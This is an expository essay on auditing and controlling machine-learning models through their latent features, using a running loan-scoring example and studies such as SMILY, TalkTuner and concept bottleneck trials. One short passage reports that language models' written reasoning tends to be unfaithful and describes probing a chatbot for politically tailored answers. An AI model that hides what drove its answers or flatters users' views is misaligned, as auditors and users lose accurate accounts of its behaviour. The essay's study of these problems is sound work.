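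White-box access gives auditors more ways to search for faults. They can use gradients to find inputs that make the model fail, or change latent values directly to see which changes have dangerous effects. Casper and colleagues say that some faults are easier to find in the latent space because the model represents important concepts there in a more abstract form.

If an auditor of the lender's model took the refused application and raised z₃ from 0 to 10, the score would jump from 6 to 56. This applicant could not have z₁ = 18 and z₃ = 10 at once, because the first requires a debt of 12 and the second a debt of 50. But the jump would prompt the auditor to look for real applications that activate z₃. Following the gradient would be less useful here, because a search for higher scores would move away from the fault. At a debt of 12, a little more debt lowers the score.

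Casper and colleagues also think that internal evidence can help to rule out a fault. Suppose an auditor wants to check that a chatbot doesn't change its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Using queries alone, the auditor can only collect examples in which it doesn't. An auditor who can see the chatbot's activations can also train classifiers to predict a user's stated politics from them. If every classifier fails, the chatbot probably lacks the information it would need to tailor its answers. This would be stronger evidence than a list of examples, although a classifier can also fail because it is too simple to detect the information.

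Some of the most useful evidence is outside the model. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors also see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, which they call "outside-the-box" access. From the lender's records, an auditor would learn that a manager had vetted people with large debts, which explains why z₃ had appeared. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives a real example from Facebook, whose news feed around 2017 gave a reaction, such as an angry face, five times as much weight as a "like" when ranking posts. The company's own researchers later found that posts drawing angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation. An earlier audit of the ranking formula might have made the company reconsider the weighting.

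The same paper nevertheless argues that query access to the finished model is the minimum an auditor needs. Two models with the same training data, training procedure or architecture can behave very differently, so auditors have to test the one that people will use. The paper compares querying a model to crash-testing a car, and accessing its weights to inspecting every component. Querying lets auditors run the same test on models with different designs and learn how a system behaves in practice, without being experts in the technology or seeing the company's secrets.

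Auditors also have to be free to choose the queries. New York City requires an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, using records of past decisions. Other test data is allowed only if there are too few records for a statistically significant result. An audit of the lender's model under a similar rule could miss z₃ because few people with large debts had applied. An auditor who could invent applications would need only one, with a debt of 50, to detect it.

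The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* accepts that auditors often need more than queries, for example to find out what the developers intended. Casper and colleagues respond to the worry about trade secrets by suggesting that auditors could run their tests on the developer's servers without copying the model, or work at the developer's offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

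### When internal evidence misleads

Looking inside a model can also mislead an auditor. Suppose the lender's model had a fourth feature, also equal to max(0, D − 40) but with a weight of −5. The third and fourth features would cancel out, so an auditor who read only z₃ would report a fault that did not exist. An auditor could also miss a real fault if the network spread it over 50 features with a weight of 0.1 each, because none of them would look important by itself. In both cases the auditor could find out whether the fault existed by submitting an application with a debt of 50.

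Pictures and names of latent features can also mislead. Engineers sometimes study a feature by generating an artificial input that activates it as strongly as possible, as Olah's team did with curves. For z₃, this would be a form with the largest debt the program allows, perhaps 500. An engineer might call the feature "extreme debt" and dismiss it as irrelevant to ordinary applicants, even though it starts to raise scores at a debt of 40.

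The blur experiments by Adebayo and colleagues are a more direct warning, because the concept method read the network's activations and still missed a fault the researchers had planted. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled thorough analysis to large models. Internal evidence is therefore most useful for deciding what to test.

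### Reading a language model's own account

A validator may not be able to rely on a language model's written reasoning, since Casper and colleagues report that the reasons such models give for their decisions tend not to be faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* and the reply by Zaman and Srivastava differ on whether reasoning that omits a hint is unfaithful or only incomplete.

The distinction matters little for validation, because a validator is looking for the influence that the text leaves out. Written reasoning may be better evidence when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without it. But even a completely faithful account covers only one case. If the lender's model could describe how it scored the refused applicant, it would mention income, debt and the address, but not z₃, which had no effect on that score.

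### Which checks an end user can make

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *AI Explainability* that an expert user, such as a doctor or the remote pilot of a drone, may want explanations either to decide how far to trust a particular prediction before acting on it or to find out whether the model complies with regulations. The second purpose is closer to validation.

A loan officer can do some validation. With a what-if tool, the officer can enter a debt of 50 and see within seconds that the model approves the loan. The lender could supply a list of extreme cases to try, so the officer would not have to suspect the fault beforehand. If the model approved a loan for someone with an income of 30 and a debt of 50, most officers would know from experience that something was wrong, even without an explanation, though a developer who has never worked in lending might not.

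Seeing the latent features would add very little to this. The refused applicant would see "z₃ = 0", and so would almost everyone else. The value would change only when somebody with a large debt applied, and by then the approval itself would reveal the fault.

Medical images are a harder case. If a network diagnoses arthritis because of a hospital tag and the patient has arthritis, the doctor sees a correct diagnosis and has no reason to object. A latent feature labelled "hospital tag" could then reveal that the network relied on the tag. However, a heat map might also highlight the tag, and participants in Müller and Klausing's railway study did not rate the AI lower when its concepts all shared an irrelevant background. If the developers understand the feature well enough to label it, they can also retrain the network without the tags before a doctor uses it.

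End users can't reasonably do the other checks at work. An officer cannot run 20,000 queries between appointments, compare the model with a normal one or go through the training records. Winter and colleagues note that people who use a machine-learning service typically have no access to its internal workings. Developers have that access and can change the model, and auditors can get it under the safeguards that Casper and colleagues describe. They are the ones who need to examine z₃. The officer needs to know what they found, for example that the model's scores are unreliable for debts above 40, and needs someone to tell when a decision looks wrong.

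## Whether access to internals gives users better control

People can control a model by taking over from it, correcting one of its decisions, or steering its later behavior. A driver takes over when an automated car reaches a situation it cannot handle. A radiologist corrects a finding on one X-ray. A pathologist steers an image search by telling it to weight one kind of tissue more heavily. The driver may have only seconds to act, while the radiologist and pathologist have time to look at a screen, so showing latent features could help with one task and interfere with another.

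### Taking over

Delseny and colleagues call a system controllable if its end user can control it effectively. They describe a monitor that hands over from the model to a person if an input is unlike the training data, or if the model cannot separate the possible answers with enough confidence.

The driver of an automated car has too little time to consider the model's internal logic. According to Delseny and colleagues, the driver needs to understand what the system does in general terms, where its limits are and how to carry on without it. It would also help the driver to know what the car does while it waits for them to take over, such as slowing down in its lane. The driver does not need a precise account of how outputs depend on inputs, so the argument counts against a detailed black-box explanation as much as against a white-box one.

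Suppose snow has covered the lane markings. A message such as "lane markings not visible, steer now" tells the driver both the reason and what to do. A display of latent features might show that the features for lane markings had fallen to zero, but the driver would have to work out what that meant. The monitor that produces the message may well use those features, but the driver sees only the message.

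For drivers who must supervise the car constantly and step in whenever they disagree with it, Delseny and colleagues suggest drawing the threats the car has identified and its planned path over the driver's view of the road. Whether this is a white-box display depends on what one counts as the system, because a detected pedestrian is an output of the object-recognition program but an intermediate result for the car as a whole. The detection is useful to the driver because it corresponds to something they can see through the windscreen.

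The argument is plausible, but Delseny and colleagues derive it from the nature of the task and report no experiment of their own. The experiments on understanding and trust are only indirect evidence, because participants were not in an emergency. The apartment experiments suggest that extra information about a model can stop people from noticing something odd, even when they are not in a hurry. Latent controls can also take time to use. In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019), pathologists took a median of 15 seconds for each adjustment of a slider that represented a medical concept, and a median of 91 seconds for a series of adjustments. Comparing images of tissue takes longer than glancing at a warning, but a driver could not spend anything like that long.

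A direct test would compare how quickly and safely drivers in a simulator respond when the car hands over control, with and without information about the model's internals. The test would also have to include training, since drivers could study the system before the journey, when they have more time. Doctors have more time than drivers to review a model's output, and may also be able to correct the findings on which it bases a diagnosis.

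### Correcting one decision

A concept bottleneck model allows a correction of this kind. If the user thinks one of its named concepts is wrong, they replace it, which gives a new list c′. The program then recalculates only the last step, g, which turns the concepts into an answer:

y′ = g(c′)

If a model fails to detect the stripes on a sparrow's chest and predicts the wrong species, the user can switch "striped chest" on, and the model may then predict the right one.

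The loan officer can do the same by setting z₂ to zero, which raises the refused applicant's score to 18. But changing the years at the address from two to five would have the same effect. Every pair of values that the model can compute for z₁ and z₂ corresponds to some application form, so access to the latent features gives the officer no result that they couldn't get from a what-if tool. The lender would only have to make sure that the trial entry of five years didn't overwrite the true entry of two.

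Images are different because no single input corresponds to a concept. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes two ways to correct a model that looks for dots on skin. The user can set the concept to zero if the model reports dots on unmarked skin, or edit the picture to make the dots stand out if the model misses them. A radiologist could likewise switch off "bone spurs" with one click, whereas removing a spur from the X-ray would take careful editing and might alter something else the network responds to.

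The radiologist could also ignore the model and write down a different grade of arthritis. Recalculating the answer is most useful to someone who can judge the concept better than the conclusion. For example, most people can see whether a bird's chest has stripes, but few know which species of sparrow has them.

Control also depends on whether the model's last step uses the concept as its name suggests. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested corrections by replacing the predicted concepts with their true values. This usually made the answers more accurate, but it slightly increased the error of one model trained with much more weight on the final answer than on the concepts.

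Because of leakage, making a concept value more accurate can make the decision worse. In the lender's model with the single concept "recently arrived", a value of 0.91 leads to approval and 0.99 to refusal, because the decimals carry information about debt. An officer checks an applicant with little debt, confirms that they arrived recently and enters 1. The last step treats this like 0.99 and refuses the loan.

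### Corrections without people

Researchers often call these tests "human intervention" even when no person makes the corrections. *Concept Bottleneck Models* used an "oracle", a program that could look up the true value of any concept.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports gains of 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points from a similar procedure. The model describes a picture in words and then classifies the description. For pictures from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong, a program added the top-ranked concept of the correct class to the description. The program had to know the correct class to choose that concept, but someone who needs the model to find the class, such as a doctor making a diagnosis, would not know it.

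In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a program strengthened every concept that the dataset's labels marked as present. A mild increase gave the best balance between fixing wrong answers and preserving right ones, so strengthening even the right concepts too much can do harm.

In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins and Raman (2023) point out that people also make mistakes and are often unsure. They collected people's uncertain judgements about the concepts in bird pictures and found that training on uncertain labels may help a model cope with uncertain corrections. Results with an oracle are therefore closer to an upper limit on what a careful expert could achieve than to an estimate of what users will achieve.

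### Corrections by doctors and card players

In the first study in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 doctors and trainees with dermatology expertise each diagnosed ten pictures of skin with the help of a model that diagnosed 70% of them correctly. They could correct the model by moving a slider for each of its concepts, such as "plaque" or "scale", and see whether its diagnosis changed.

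Seven of the 12 participants used the sliders. They made 93 changes, only 14 of which altered the model's diagnosis. Participants who made changes diagnosed 78.6% of the pictures correctly, compared with 78.0% for those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The doctors agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 66% of the pictures where they used the sliders and on 82% of the others. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that corrections help people trust a model only as much as its accuracy warrants, because 66% is close to the model's accuracy of 70%. But the doctors may have used the sliders when they already disagreed with the diagnosis. A doctor can also agree with a model 70% of the time without agreeing in the cases where it is right.

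In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. Its concepts described the cards, such as the total value of the player's hand. Players who saw the concepts chose better moves than players who saw only the advice. Of the 52 who could also change the concepts, 23 did. When they made changes, they agreed with the model on 87% of moves instead of 77%, but their moves were not significantly better. Furby and colleagues warn that being able to make corrections can lead people to trust a model too much.

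The corrections often made the concepts more accurate without making the model's answers more accurate. Furby and colleagues suggest that the models weighted the concepts differently from people. A user can therefore correct the concepts that look wrong to them without improving the model's answers.

### A larger trial with emails and sparrows

These studies were small, and the blackjack players had to use a continuous slider for facts that are either true or false. Bogani, Debole and colleagues ran a larger trial with simple on-off concepts in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026). They analysed the answers of 705 participants recruited online. About half decided whether emails were fraudulent, a familiar task with vague concepts such as "time pressure". The others distinguished two species of sparrow, an unfamiliar task with visible concepts such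 as "white throat".

Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model got right. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone, with the model's answer, with the answer and six concepts, or with the answer and six concepts they could change. The table gives the share of correct judgements.

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
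| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the concepts did not make them significantly more accurate than showing only the answer in either task, and letting them change the concepts added at most one percentage point. But among the emails that the model got wrong, people who could see the concepts but not change them judged 68% correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. This is evidence for showing users some of the latent space, but not for letting them edit it.

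Participants mostly used the controls as the designers intended. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and only 5% of the right ones. In the email task, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones, probably because it is harder to say whether an email conveys time pressure. Participants identified 88% of sparrows correctly when they changed at least one concept, compared with 79% when they changed none. Changing concepts made no difference to accuracy with emails.

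About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, accuracy on sparrows rose to 86%, a barely significant improvement over the answer alone (p = 0.049). However, this exclusion undoes the random assignment, because those who used the controls may already have been more motivated. The researchers reply that the same exclusion did not improve the results for emails. That makes motivation a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, since extra effort may help more in an unfamiliar task.

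The sparrow task was also unusually favourable because Bogani and colleagues chose pictures in which every concept was clearly visible and checked the labels by hand. A hospital could not select its patients' X-rays for clarity.

People who changed concepts gave the model a lower rating on whether it could do better than a human novice than people who saw only its answer. They may have noticed its mistakes. That would be useful if it made them more careful when the model was wrong, but overall trust scores did not differ significantly between the two groups.

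Neither this trial nor the one by Furby and colleagues included a group that could change the picture, email or cards and see the model's new answer, so the results do not show whether editing a concept works better than a what-if tool. They suggest that editing helps, if at all, when users can recognise the concepts but do not know what follows from them.

### From one correction to many

An ordinary correction affects only one case, so users have to correct the same mistake each time they find it. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) proposes reusing corrections by applying them automatically in suitable cases, which would let users steer the system's later decisions.

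It is hard to decide which cases are suitable. Suppose the officer sets z₂ to zero because the refused applicant moved for a new job, and the system does the same for later applicants with similar latent values. Somebody else with z₁ = 18 and z₂ = 3 may have moved because a landlord evicted them for not paying rent. Neither the form nor z₁ and z₂ record why people moved, so the system would approve both loans even if the officer's reason applied only to the first.

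### Steering an image search

Cai and colleagues limited steering to a single search. Their program, SMILY, helps pathologists find images of past patients' tissue that resemble a new patient's. A network turns each image into 128 numbers, which give its position in a latent space, and the program returns the images nearest to the new one. What counts as similar depends on the case, since a pathologist may care about gland shape in one image and inflammation in another.

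The program therefore offers sliders for concepts such as "fused glands". Each slider uses a concept activation vector v, which the researchers calculated from images that pathologists had labelled. Moving the slider by an amount a shifts the search to a new position:

q′ = q + a·v

The network stays the same. About 20 labelled images were enough to find a direction close to the one found with the full set, so adding a concept takes little work. To check the sliders, pathologists compared search results with and without the shift, not knowing which was which. In 99% of cases, the shifted results showed more of the intended concept.

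Twelve other pathologists then assessed six difficult prostate images each, three with SMILY and three with a conventional search that only listed similar images. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the images from SMILY as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7) and said SMILY took less effort (2.8 against 3.3). They also trusted it more, and all of them preferred it.

The pathologists' diagnoses were not significantly more accurate, but the study was too small to detect a subtle difference. It also tested the concept sliders together with other tools and did not measure how much the sliders contributed on their own. Pathologists could also crop the image to search for one region, or pick a few results and ask for more like them. Cropping is a black-box control because it changes only the input.

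The pathologists also used cropping to test the program. When the search returned something surprising, they wondered whether they had missed a sign of disease or the program had made a mistake. Some cut out the part of the image they suspected of misleading the program and searched again. The concept sliders let a pathologist look at a range of past cases, from separate to fused glands, and judge where the new patient belonged. This would be hard to do by editing the patient's image.

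### A dashboard for a chatbot

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a system that uses a chatbot's activations to estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and shows the user those estimates. The chatbot was Llama 2, an open model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

For each attribute, the researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations from made-up conversations. The dashboard shows the results as percentages, such as how likely the user is to be male. If the user pins "male", the program adds a vector to the activations in ten of the network's layers and the chatbot writes a new answer. This vector was trained differently from the one behind the percentage, because that worked better for control. Users may therefore think they are correcting the displayed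 percentage when they are changing something slightly different.

The controls changed the chatbot's answers. The researchers generated answers under opposite settings, such as high and low education, and asked another language model to match each answer to its setting. It matched at least 93% of the pairs correctly for every attribute.

Nineteen people then used TalkTuner to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise programme. Sixteen were students or researchers, and all had a degree or were highly educated for their age. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over whole conversations, it was right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%).

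Participants liked being able to see and change the chatbot's assumptions about them. One man had received suggestions for dresses without having mentioned his gender, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot was treating him as a woman, which he might not have guessed otherwise. Nearly half of the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. Some women got more detailed advice when they set their gender to "male", and one said she was sad that the settings that produced a better answer did not match who she was.

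Once users know about such an assumption, they can often correct it in words. The man could have written that he wanted men's clothes. Five participants said they preferred the buttons to writing long descriptions of themselves, but the study did not compare the two methods or measure whether anyone got better advice. It did show that the dashboard helped people notice assumptions and gave them a stronger sense of control. However, several participants were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's guesses about them, particularly when the guesses were wrong.

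### What else an edit changes

Steering a latent feature can have effects that its name does not describe. When Chen and colleagues set the user's socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before. In the user study, one participant asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, then lowered the same setting and got an eight-day one. A user who wanted cheaper hotels would probably notice the missing days, but might believe the false statement about flights.

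The pathologists had a similar problem. At its highest setting, the slider for fused glands returned some images of harmless tissue with small dots that looked like tightly fused glands. When they moved the slider the other way, they expected to see separate glands but sometimes got tissue with no glands at all. Cai and colleagues improved this by training the vector on examples of the opposite concept.

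The loan model provides a worked example of such a side effect. The direction that seemed to represent students was (−0.6, 0.8). Suppose the officer has a slider for this direction, labelled "student", and turns it down by 2 for the refused applicant, who is not a student. This changes z₁ from 18 to 19.2 and z₂ from 3 to 1.4. The score becomes 19.2 − 4 × 1.4 = 13.6, and the model approves the loan. Moving the slider had the same effect as raising the applicant's income and lengthening their stay at the address, because the direction represented only income and length of stay.

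Feature names are even less certain when another model writes them. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for exploring the features that sparse autoencoders find in a language model. It uses one autoencoder for each of the model's 26 layers, each with 16,384 features, and a language model supplied the feature descriptions. A person can search for a concept, see which texts activate a feature, and strengthen or weaken that feature to observe how the model's writing changes.

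In one demonstration, a user examined a feature whose description mentioned plants. Strengthening it made the model write more about plants in a story about a garden. But the feature also responded strongly to the word "plant" when it meant a factory. If someone relied on the description and weakened the feature to get less gardening advice, they might also affect what the model wrote about power plants.

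Li and colleagues asked 12 people to use their tool to find a feature for negative emotions and then explore a topic of their own. Participants rated every part of the tool above 4 out of 5, including the part for steering the model. However, all were computer science students who had worked on language models, and the study did not compare the tool with any other. Participants rated how useful the tool seemed, so the study does not show whether they steered the model successfully. One said it sometimes took several attempts to learn anything meaningful from steering. A person without their training would probably find it harder to tell whether the description or the setting was wrong.

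### Steering towards what one already believes

A user can control a system as intended and still be misled by the result. Pathologists use the amount of gland fusion to distinguish two grades of prostate cancer. If a pathologist suspects the more serious grade and turns up the "fused glands" slider, the search will tend to return more past cases of that grade. Some participants in the study by Cai and colleagues felt reassured when more images appeared in the category they expected. But the new images reflect the slider as well as the patient's tissue, so they are weaker evidence than they seem.

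One pathologist worried about putting too much of their own interpretation into the search. Cai and colleagues saw no sign that diagnoses got worse, although their study could have missed a small effect. They suggest the program could show adjustments the user has not tried, or flag when a change has strengthened the evidence for a different diagnosis.

TalkTuner users change settings that affect the advice they receive themselves, whereas a loan officer's changes affect the applicant. An officer who likes an applicant could set z₂ to zero and get a score of 18, which would look like the model's own assessment. If the officer openly overruled the model, the file would show a score of 6 and a human decision to approve the loan. A lender that allows officers to edit latent features should therefore record the original score, the edited score and the officer's reason for the change.
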